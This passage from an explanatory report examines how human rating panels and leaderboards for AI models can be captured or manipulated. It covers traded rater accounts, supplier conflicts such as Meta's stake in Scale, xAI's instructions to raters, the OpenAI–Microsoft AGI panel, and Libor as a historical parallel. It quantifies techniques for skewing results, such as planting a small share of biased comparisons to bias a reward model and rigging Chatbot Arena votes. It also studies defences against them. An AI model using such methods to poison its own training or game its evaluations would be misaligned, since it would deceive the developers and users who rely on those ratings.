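So part of this market is a scam against buyers. The reporters have strong evidence that people offer and seek accounts, but their evidence that people used borrowed accounts for real rating work depends on what the workers told and showed them. Outlier did not answer their specific questions, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. One man who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests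 that these checks catch some of the traded accounts.

Someone using a borrowed account has lied about who they are but isn't necessarily trying to change the verdict. They may rate carefully, if only to keep the account open. Identity still matters for a small panel, because a developer that sets quotas or reweights votes by country will count the wrong people, and someone with 40 accounts could fill all three places on a panel. There is no proven case of anyone buying accounts to favour a particular AI system.

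### Meta and its rivals' supplier

Scale has worked for several competing developers, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang.

OpenAI's withdrawal from Scale AI became public within days of Meta's deal, in a Bloomberg report by Metz (2025), *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but pulled back, according to Sacra, a company-research service. The timing suggests that Meta's stake drove clients away, but it doesn't show how seriously each was already considering leaving.

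When a developer buys ratings from a competitor's partner, the competitor might learn the developer's plans, because the supplier sees answers from unreleased models and the rules for grading them. The supplier could also tilt the ratings, for example by assigning its least careful raters to the developer's project or training raters to reward a style the developer doesn't want. The developer might find this hard to distinguish from ordinary spam.

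Sacra attributes the departures to the first worry. Stealing information would be easier than tilting ratings, since it requires only access, while tilting requires the cooperation of people who might reveal it. There is no proven case of Meta doing either. The purchase is a well-documented conflict of interest because it gave a competitor a large share in the company that chooses, trains and pays the raters, but it does not demonstrate capture.

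Suppliers may also misrepresent who is on a panel, for profit rather than to obtain a particular verdict. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites a year-long investigation by the media organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that Scale recruited thousands of highly qualified people and left them idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. If that is right, a client could believe it had bought expert judgement when most of the experts never rated anything.

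Outsiders may also have been able to tamper with ratings. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read. Business Insider examined 85 of these documents, which included instructions for raters, and found that some were open to editing. If the editable ones included instructions, a stranger could have changed what raters looked for.

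### When does an instruction become capture?

Every developer tells its raters what to value. In an OpenAI project called Lily, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and give lower ratings to replies that flatter the user too much or describe ChatGPT as if it were human. These instructions, though few people would object to them, give the developer the same kind of control over the ratings as instructions about politics do.

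Three tests help to separate ordinary management from capture.

A panel's independence depends on who can remove a rater and for what reasons. Dismissing someone for copying a chatbot protects the panel, but if a developer dismisses a rater over a considered verdict it disliked, the remaining verdicts are worthless as independent evidence.

A developer that sees the results before anyone else can manipulate the published record, even if every rater is honest, by publishing the favourable results and dropping the rest. In the earlier invented example, with three raters and 200 questions, luck alone gave the win rate a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Suppose the new assistant is no better than the old one. If the developer commissions five such comparisons, each with new raters and new questions, and publishes only the best, it will report a win rate of about 56% on average.

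If raters can't disclose their instructions or their disagreements, outsiders can't discover problems with either. Cox's sources were not allowed to speak to the press, and the Communications Workers of America complains of restrictive confidentiality agreements across the industry.

Commercial rating projects will often fail all three tests. Failing them matters little if the raters only stand in for the developer's designers, as Coyne's first account allows, but a great deal if the developer presents the ratings to others as proof that a model is safe, neutral or better than a competitor's.

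The best-documented political example is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Business Insider obtained its training document for raters, whom xAI calls tutors, and spoke to seven current and former employees. BusinessGhana republished the February 2025 article as *Inside Grok’s war on woke*. In the document, xAI told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also listed ten principles, including being unbiased and not moralising, and gave sample answers with ratings already attached.

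In one sample, a user asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its effects on marginalised groups may differ. xAI rated this a violation of its principles because the word "however" weakened what should have been "a hard yes". A tutor who considered the added context accurate and useful would still have had to mark the answer down.

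Other samples are harder to read as political. xAI approved an answer that described the "one-drop rule", an old American standard for deciding who was Black, as antiquated and overly simple. It also told tutors that Grok should not impose opinions on users, but should avoid claiming that both sides have merit when they don't.

Four employees said the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one of them thought xAI's training process for tutors was meant to filter out people with left-leaning views. But another employee, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to Business Insider.

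The instructions are well documented, because reporters saw them and confirmed the employees' identities. The claim about filtering tutors by their politics is one anonymous person's impression. The article doesn't compare ratings from before and after the instructions, so it can't show how much they changed Grok.

xAI clearly controls its tutors' jobs. It employs them directly, while its competitors rely mostly on outside contractors, according to Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. In one evening in 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of about 1,500 people on the team, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* describes. The reported reason was a change of strategy, and the company continued to hire specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. That is a commercial explanation, and the layoffs are not evidence that xAI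 selected tutors by their opinions. They do show how quickly one company can replace a third of its panel.

Taken literally, the definition of capture fits xAI and most other developers that rate their own models. CBS News notes that developers generally write detailed manuals of the ethical positions they prefer. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that little is known about how OpenAI or Meta handle divisive political subjects in training. xAI may therefore look unusual partly because its manual leaked, although Mittelstadt also thought xAI was the biggest company actively trying to take a political position.

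A company is entitled to build a chatbot with a point of view, but Musk described the goal as a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Ratings from people who must follow xAI's answer key can show that Grok matches xAI's idea of the truth, but they aren't independent evidence for that idea.

### Owners who judge their own systems

Some researchers serve as raters in their own studies. This is a conflict of interest, because a good result is easier to publish, but it is not evidence that any of them cheated.

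Hiding which system produced each answer removes much of the opportunity to tilt the ratings, although someone who has worked on a system for months may recognise its style. Authors who publish the answers along with their ratings make it easier to challenge the results than most companies do, because anyone who doubts the ratings can recruit a new panel to judge the same answers.

Companies have a stronger motive because customers and investors notice public rankings. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, critics made an unproven allegation that it had inflated the models' performance figures. Meta called the claim "simply not true" and blamed early bugs for the models' mixed performance, according to Fortune (2025).

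LMArena's public leaderboards rank AI models by visitors' votes. According to AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI had used contractors on Scale's Outlier platform to raise Grok 3's position on an LMArena coding leaderboard. The contractors allegedly supplied prompts resembling the tasks that LMArena's visitors set. LMArena's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model.

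His defence is reasonable as far as manipulation goes, because the visitors would still be voting honestly for the answers they preferred, unlike people who cast false votes on a leaderboard. But a model trained on one kind of task can rank higher than its performance on other tasks justifies. This account is also second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what xAI did.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

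One high-stakes decision planned for a small panel was whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the two companies' partnership, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, which had a large financial stake in the decision, could originally decide alone whether its own system qualified.

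In October 2025 the companies changed the agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify it, as Microsoft (2025) announced. Several things depended on AGI or on the panel's verdict:

- The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud service's exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through an API (a connection for other companies' software), would last until AGI.
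- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's announcement didn't specify who would appoint the panel, who could remove a member, who would see the verdict first or whether a member could publish a dissent. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two companies would appoint the panel themselves and had not disclosed the members or the criteria. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* treats who would appoint the panel as an open question.

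Appointing the panel jointly might have limited bias. A positive verdict would have given OpenAI more freedom at the expense of Microsoft's exclusive rights, so each company had a reason to object if the other chose friendly experts. But Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so their interests could have converged. Even if both companies accepted a panel, it would not necessarily have been independent enough for the public to rely on its verdict.

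It is also unclear what the experts would have had to judge. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a 2024 report by The Information that an earlier, undisclosed agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. If that definition still applied, the panel needed profit forecasters at least as much as machine learning experts. A joint statement in February 2026 said only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

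Two months later the verdict lost most of its financial importance. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

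Willison infers from this that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The inference is sound for the payments and the exclusive rights. But OpenAI didn't mention AGI, the panel or the rights to confidential research in its announcement, so the companies haven't publicly confirmed that they abolished the panel. It may still help decide when Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's research methods.

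## How much can a few dishonest raters change, and which combining rules limit it?

Suppose five honest raters score an answer 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 6.8 and the median, the middle score, is 7. If the last rater reports 0 instead of 8, the mean drops to 5.2 but the median only drops to 6. No report from that rater could move the median below 6 or above 7, because the other four scores are 6, 6, 7 and 7.

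When raters vote between two answers, one dishonest vote can change the result only if the other votes are evenly split. Suppose each honest rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, and a dishonest rater always votes for the worse one.

| Panel size | Items that one dishonest rater decides | Panel is right, all honest | Panel is right, one dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 78% | 49% |
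| 5 | 26% | 84% | 65% |
| 11 | 10% | 92% | 85% |

With one saboteur, panels of three and five are less accurate than a single honest rater. Two saboteurs fully control a panel of three, and they cut accuracy to 34% on a panel of five and 73% on a panel of eleven.

If 5% of the pool is dishonest and the developer assigns raters at random, 14% of panels of three include at least one dishonest rater, but fewer than 1% include two. Accuracy over the whole dataset falls only from 78% to 74%. The danger is greater if dishonest raters can choose their items or if one person holds several accounts.

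A rater who wants one system to win an evaluation has an easier task than a saboteur. Suppose two assistants are equally good, honest raters choose between them at random, and one of three raters always votes for the new assistant. The new assistant's win rate rises from 50% to 67% if the developer counts every vote separately, and to 75% if it counts majority verdicts. Majority voting would cancel the dishonest votes if the two honest raters always agreed, but it increases their effect when honest raters are undecided.

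### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of a combining rule is the smallest share of raters who can push the result to any value they like. The table gives it as a number of raters. A trimmed mean drops some of the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest, as the administrators of the interest-rate benchmark Libor did with banks' estimates.

| Rule | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 |
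|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one score from each end | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 6 |

With K raters, the breakdown point is 1/K for the mean and just over half for the median. For a trimmed mean that drops m scores from each end, it is (m + 1)/K. On a panel of three, dropping one score from each end leaves only the middle one, so the trimmed mean and the median are the same.

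Strictly, the definition suits scores with no upper or lower limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, one rater can move the mean by at most 3.3 points on a panel of three, or 0.9 on a panel of eleven. Dishonest raters still have some influence below the breakdown point. In the example with five scores, replacing the 8 with a 0 lowered the trimmed mean from 6.67 to 6.33.

The median is also a poor defence when honest raters are divided. If five raters score an answer 2, 2, 9, 9 and 9, the median is 9. If one rater switches from 9 to 2, the median drops to 2, while the mean falls only from 6.2 to 4.8. A lone rater can shift the median only as far as the next honest score, but on a divisive question that score may be far away.

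If all raters are honest and their errors follow a bell curve, a large panel that uses the median needs about 57% more people to be as precise as one that uses the mean.

### A small share of biased training data

A reward model learns from thousands of verdicts, so a rater can influence it without controlling any panel. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer formatted answers. They started with comparisons from a public dataset that GPT-4 had scored, and removed every one that contained the formatting under study. They then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in formatting and the formatted answer was always marked as better.

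The test for each reward model used 200 other pairs that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Chooses the answer with a list | Chooses the answer with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

About 100 comparisons in a dataset of 70,000, or 0.14%, were enough to produce most of the preference for lists. A language model trained with biased reward models used more of the favoured formatting in its answers.

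These conditions made it unusually easy to train the bias into the model. When two answers differ only in that one has a list, a reward model can reduce its training loss only by scoring lists higher. The team had also removed the honest comparisons that might have counteracted this. Real raters seldom see two answers with identical content, and real datasets contain many comparisons in which the answer with a list is rejected.

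The experiment is still relevant to small panels. If 150 people share a project equally and each item gets one rating, every rater supplies 0.67% of the data. Putting three raters on each item would help less than it seems to, because honest raters have little reason to prefer either of two answers with the same content. If the two honest raters vote at random, they split on half of these items, and a dishonest third rater decides the result.

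Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue against deleting the formatted comparisons as a defence, because this discards much of the data and weakens the reward model. They also report that their model still preferred bold text after this filtering, in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, but with so few pairs that result could be little more than chance.

### How few votes can change a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, LMArena's original leaderboard, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks all the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Two studies simulated dishonest voting using about 1.7 million past votes, and assumed that the dishonest voters could usually recognise the models.

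*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) counts the votes needed to promote or demote a chosen model. Moving a top-five model one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of the eight cases. Near the bottom of the leaderboard, where models had received fewer votes, 126 to 259 votes were enough. The site picks the models for each comparison at random, so a dishonest voter would also have to go through many comparisons that didn't include the chosen model. With those included, a one-place move near the top took 10,000 to 196,000 comparisons.

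*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient strategy and reports that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's ranking. In an idealised simulation, 20,000 votes cast this way raised a model about ten places on average, compared with four under the simpler strategy. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

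The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because Min and colleagues count every comparison a dishonest voter judges, while the other study separately reports votes on comparisons that include the chosen model. Neither study shows that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard, and its operators told the first research team that they knew of no attempts.

The researchers also tested or proposed several defences:

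- **Accounts and limits.** Requiring a login, limiting votes per account and adding CAPTCHA puzzles all make dishonest voting more expensive. LMArena already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins. None of these would stop a wealthy attacker who hired enough people to vote from real accounts.
- **Blocking repetitive voters.** Suspending people who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one crude strategy. Less repetitive voters could avoid this.
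- **Discarding surprising votes.** Min and colleagues also discarded any vote against a model that past results gave a high chance of winning. Even with a strict cut-off of 70%, their strategies still raised a model by six or seven places, down from nine or ten with a lenient one.

Discarding surprising votes also distorts honest results. If honest raters prefer one model to another 75% of the time, a 70% cut-off discards every vote for the weaker model, so the stronger model wins every remaining vote.

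A leaderboard can depend on a handful of votes even when every rater is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of results whose removal would change the leader.

| Results | Who judged | Removals that change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
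| NBA basketball | Nobody (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both decisive Chatbot Arena votes, a leading model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A Bradley–Terry model adjusts scores roughly in proportion to how unexpected a result is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

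Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models were nearly tied, so a change in their order is weak evidence about their quality. The basketball result shows that human judgement isn't the only cause of this fragility, because a few surprising outcomes can decide a close contest however those outcomes are produced.

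They suggest that MT-bench held up better because it used experts and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, and they found that a ranking's stability depends on the gaps between the models' scores. Replacing people with AI judges gave no consistent improvement.

### Open crowds and closed panels

An open leaderboard and a closed panel have almost opposite weaknesses. Anyone can vote on an open leaderboard, so a dishonest person can keep adding votes until they have enough. A thousand votes are only 0.06% of 1.7 million, but that hardly matters if another thousand are easy to add. The site's best protection is to make each extra vote harder to add.

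Outsiders can't add votes to a closed panel, and the developer can check who each rater is. But if three people each judge 200 questions, bribing one of them gives control of a third of the votes, far more than any attacker had in the Chatbot Arena simulations. Choosing the raters gives even more influence over the result, and the developer or its supplier does that as part of its normal work.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that known raters give researchers more control over qualifications, backgrounds and incentives. However, their verdicts may be less representative of ordinary use. Where people trade rater accounts, even a closed panel may include raters the developer doesn't know.

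### When does lying pay?

Some raters might misreport to bring a trained model closer to their own taste, rather than to damage it. A combining rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Majority voting between two answers is strategyproof, meaning that raters gain nothing by voting against their own preference, because doing so can only help the answer they like less. This doesn't limit the influence of a saboteur, who wants the worse answer to win and can vote for it sincerely.

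With three or more options, lying can pay. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under a Borda count, a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Of two other established voting methods, one picks A from the same ballots and the other picks B. If two of the nine voters who put B first falsely move C from second place to third, C drops to 23 points and B wins.

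Reward models can create the same temptation. According to earlier work described in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), training on everyone's comparisons together can act like a Borda count when raters differ in ways the developer hasn't recorded.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of lying by raters. In its mathematical model, each of k raters judges a fixed set of comparisons. An answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, such as warmth or caution. Honest raters choose according to their true weights, following the Bradley–Terry formula, and dishonest ones choose as if they had other weights. The developer wants the language model whose answers have the highest average value to the raters.

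Suppose one rater cares only about warmth and another only about caution. Answer A has half a unit of each. Answer B has three quarters of a unit of warmth and no caution. A developer that adds up the two raters' values gets 1 for A and 0.75 for B, and so picks A.

The first rater can do better by pretending to dislike caution as much as they like warmth. A then seems worth nothing to them, so its apparent total drops to 0.5. B still scores 0.75 and wins. The lie raises the first rater's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves the second rater with nothing.

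One liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose each of five raters can express a preference of at most 10 points. Four of them value answer A at 2 points each, or 8 in total. The fifth would gain 0.1 points from answer B, which is also full of exclamation marks that nobody cares about. The fifth rater pretends to value the exclamation marks at 10 points, so B wins by 10 to 8 and the panel gives up 8 points of real value for 0.1.

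In practice, the rater would express this false preference by always choosing the answer with more exclamation marks, because the method estimates how strongly raters feel from how consistently they choose. The lie works because the honest raters' preferences are mild. If each of them had valued A at 3 points, A would have won with their total of 12.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one published method, which estimates each rater's values separately and then adds them up, such losses can be almost as large as the scale allows. They also show that a second method, which protects the least satisfied rater, rewards lying. These are worst cases built for a proof, and they don't show how often a rater would find such an opportunity.

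### Why no rule solves this completely

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections, to find out whether a better method could remove the incentive to lie. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner and can choose any of at least three options. It shows that such a rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can gain by lying, only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

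The proof turns an election into a training problem:

1. Each candidate becomes a possible answer.
2. Each voter becomes a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing.
3. If a training method is strategyproof, the election that picks whichever answer the method picks must be strategyproof too.
4. By the theorem, the method must then either follow one rater or choose from only two answers.

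A method that follows one rater or considers only two answers can choose badly. Suppose it follows one of k raters, whose favourite answer is worthless to everyone else and whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. Following that rater produces a total value of about 1, when the second choice would have produced almost k. If the method considers only two answers, both might be worthless to the raters.

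In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters delivers at most 1/k of the available value, which is a third for a panel of three and an eleventh for a panel of eleven. Collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this limit, because it applies even if the developer knows every rater's reported values exactly. A later version of the theorem shows that choosing at random doesn't raise it either.

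*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof method, one in which no rater gains by lying. The developer picks one rater by lottery and follows that person's preferences, so a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked. A saboteur on a panel of eleven decides the outcome about 9% of the time, and the other ten raters then have no influence.

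### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the theorem by adding assumptions. Their method, the pessimistic median, works in four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, since a limited number of comparisons leaves some uncertainty.
3. Take the median weight across raters for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
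4. Judge each possible language model by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the one that does best.

Suppose three raters weight warmth at 4, 1 and −2. The median is 1, so the method favours warmth. The third rater could report −100 without changing the median. The first could report 100, but the method already favours warmth. A rater who pretends to care about exclamation marks may change how many the answers contain, but can't change the result for any other feature.

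This method relies on the developer being able to adjust every feature independently. In the example where the liar ruined the panel's result, the answer the liar wanted also had exclamation marks. Features are linked in real answers too, since a more cautious answer to a medical question is usually longer. The method also assumes that the developer has listed all the features that matter, that raters' values are weighted sums of them, and that each rater's comparisons cover the whole range of possible behaviour.

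Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, the guarantees are:

most that one rater can gain by lying ≈ √(d/n)

value lost compared with the best possible model ≈ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons each rater makes. The terms with n also depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours.

The term √(d/k) arises because the median can differ from the mean, and more comparisons don't reduce it. Halving it takes four times as many raters. But going from three raters to twelve also quadruples the term k√(d/n), unless each rater judges 16 times as many comparisons. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small panels, which most need protection against a single dishonest rater.

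It also covers only the case where one rater misreports and the others' ratings stay fixed. Two raters on a panel of three could trade votes. If one mainly wants warmer answers and the other mainly wants shorter ones, each can support the other's preference, and together they outvote the third rater on both.

### Paying for honest ratings

A developer can also try to reward raters for honesty instead of changing how it combines their ratings. This is difficult for matters of taste, because there is no known answer to check against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer-prediction schemes, which base a rater's pay on other people's reports.

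**Output agreement** pays two raters when their answers match. It encourages honesty if each rater expects others to see what they see. But if a rater prefers B and knows that 80% of the pool prefers A, they would match a random partner 20% of the time by truthfully answering B and 80% of the time by answering A.

**The Bayesian truth serum** is designed to remove this pressure to conform. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The scheme rewards raters for accurate predictions and for choosing answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 20% of raters choose B when the typical prediction was 10%, those raters earn a bonus even though B lost. The theory behind the original scheme requires many raters who start from similar assumptions. A panel of three is too small to show whether an answer is more common than predicted, because one changed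 vote moves its share by 33 percentage points.

**Comparing agreement across items** removes the incentive to give the same answer every time. The scheme pays two raters according to how much more often they match on the same item than on different items. Two raters who always vote A match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

All three schemes can fail under collusion because they measure agreement, and raters can agree without being honest. Suppose honest raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time. Two of them will match on 58% of items, eight percentage points more than chance. Two colluders who always choose the longer answer will match on every item, 50 points more than chance if each answer is equally likely to be the longer one. They earn more than six times the honest raters' bonus without judging quality. Raters who separately copy the same chatbot would get much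 the same benefit without colluding.

Another approach is a VCG scheme (named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves), which charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. In the example with exclamation marks, the liar would pay 8 points to gain 0.1, so lying would leave them worse off.

But if two of the five raters each falsely claim 10 points for B, while the other three value A at 6 points in total, neither liar pays anything. B would still win by 10 to 6 if either one withdrew, so neither changes the outcome alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical, and designed their method to work without them.

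Developers can also pay raters for careful work without checking whether they agree with each other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to check raters. One measures a rater's choices against an expert's, and the other tests whether the rater's own choices are consistent. Expert checks can work badly for preferences, because a careful rater may have different tastes from the expert.

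They also compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the developer worse off than if it could observe effort directly. Checking four times as many items cuts this shortfall to about a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a fixed bonus.

These results apply only to careless raters. A dishonest rater who always favours the same system is perfectly consistent, so they would earn full pay under a consistency test.

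A developer can also reward reliable raters with more influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) defines a scheme as truthful if workers gain more long-term influence or pay by reporting honestly than by misreporting. But if the developer measures reliability by agreement with other raters, colluders will gain influence as well as money.

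*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test of raters that doesn't depend on other raters. It shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to people who tend to choose the better model. Colluders would gain from this only if they could recognise the better model. But someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style would lose influence too.

### The cost to honest minorities

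Rules that limit dishonest raters work by reducing the influence of unusual ratings, including honest ones. Suppose nine volunteers give a medical answer 8 out of 10 for safety, while two pharmacists notice a dangerous interaction and give it 1. The mean is 6.7. The median is 8, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest scores. With either of these rules, the only warning has no effect on the result, which would be the same if the two low scores came from saboteurs.

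Keeping the three most similar ratings, as NVIDIA did for its dataset, has the same weakness. So does removing a rater who gives too many unexpected answers.

A median is safe when an extreme report is almost certainly wrong, such as when raters count the words in an answer, but it is a poor choice when the developer wants to measure how opinions vary or when only a few raters can recognise a danger.

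Adding raters reduces each person's influence without discarding anyone's rating. On a panel of twenty, one dishonest rater can move the mean on a 10-point scale by at most 0.5 points. If adding raters for every item is too expensive, a developer can calculate both the mean and the median and send the items on which they differ most to new raters. On the medical answer, the 1.3-point gap would bring the pharmacists' warning to someone's attention.

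## What happened when judging panels outside AI had a stake in the result?

Simulations show how far a dishonest rater could move a result, but not how often people with something to gain try to do so. Two other kinds of panel, the banks that set the interest rate Libor and the judges of winter sports, have long public records that help answer that question.

### How Libor worked

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Lenders used it to set the interest on mortgages, student loans and company debt, and traders used it in derivatives. In *LIBOR*, Hou and Skeie (2014) put the value of contracts that depended on the rate at more than $300 trillion.

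Every working morning, a panel of banks, usually 16, stated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks. An agent for the British Bankers' Association dropped the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaged the other eight. The association then published the average with each bank's name and quote.

No bank had to show that it had borrowed at the rate it quoted, or had borrowed at all. The question was about a loan of "a reasonable market size" taken "just prior to 11 am", and banks could reasonably interpret both phrases in different ways.

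The banks also held contracts that paid out according to Libor. A bank due to receive more Libor-linked interest than it owed gained when the rate rose, and a bank that owed more than it was due gained when the rate fell. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) cites Deutsche Bank's own calculation from September 2008 that it could make or lose €68 million for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) that Libor or its euro counterpart, Euribor, moved.

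### One bank, or five together

Number the 16 quotes from lowest to highest, x1 to x16. Then

Libor = (x5 + x6 + … + x12) / 8

Suppose the bank with the lowest quote wants a higher Libor and submits a quote above everyone else's. The agent discards that quote, but every other bank has now moved down one place in the order. The four lowest quotes are x2 to x5, so x5 drops out of the average and x13 enters it:

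change in Libor = (x13 − x5) / 8

If the quotes are evenly spaced one basis point apart, Libor rises by one basis point. A bank in the middle of the panel has less influence. If the bank at x9 raises its quote to the top, Libor rises by (x13 − x9)/8, or half a basis point. A bank already among the top four can't raise Libor by quoting higher.

Up to four banks acting together can only change which of the other banks' quotes count. If the four lowest banks all move their quotes to the top, the average covers x9 to x16 and rises by four basis points in the same example. If five banks act together, the agent removes only four of their false quotes. The fifth stays in the average with a weight of one eighth, so Libor rises by one basis point for every eight that the five banks add to their quotes, without limit. This rule's breakdown point is therefore five banks out of 16.

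Some panels were smaller, such as the seven banks that set the Australian dollar rate in June 2012. The agent dropped only the highest and lowest quotes and averaged the other five, so if two banks had submitted the same extreme quote, one of the two could have stayed in the average. Using the real quotes from 29 June 2012, Eisl and colleagues show that if the bank with the lowest quote had matched the highest, a quote of 4.03% would have replaced one of 3.99% in the average, raising it by 0.8 basis points.

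They repeated the exercise for almost every working day from January 2005 to June 2012, raising the lowest one, two or three quotes to the level of the highest and leaving the others unchanged. The table gives the average change in basis points for three-month loans.

| Rate | Banks on the panel, June 2012 | One bank | Three banks | Three banks, before July 2007 | Three banks, from July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
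| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 | 1.25 | 4.58 |
| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.16 | 2.15 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Rates set by larger panels were harder to move. All three rates became much easier to move once the financial crisis began, because the banks' quotes had spread further apart.

These figures estimate how much a bank could have moved the rate, not how much any bank did, and they are on the high side because the calculation always starts with the bank that gave the lowest quote. Still, a change of 0.45 basis points would have been worth about €31 million to a bank with Deutsche Bank's total exposure, if all that exposure had been to this one rate. Eisl and colleagues found that using the median would have cut the effect by about a third. Picking one bank's quote at random would not have reduced the average effect.

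### When every bank had the same motive

The largest distortion probably came from banks wanting to look safe rather than from their contracts. The association published each quote with the bank's name, so investors could take a high quote as a sign that the bank was in trouble. Nearly every bank therefore had a reason to quote low during the crisis.

Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, used only banks' quotes to estimate how far US dollar Libor fell below their real borrowing costs. He assumed that the banks on the panel faced the same borrowing cost on average. If a bank persistently quoted less than the others, and its contracts didn't explain the gap, he attributed the difference to a wish to look safe. He treated the bank with the weakest such tendency as having none, so his estimate of the shortfall is a minimum.

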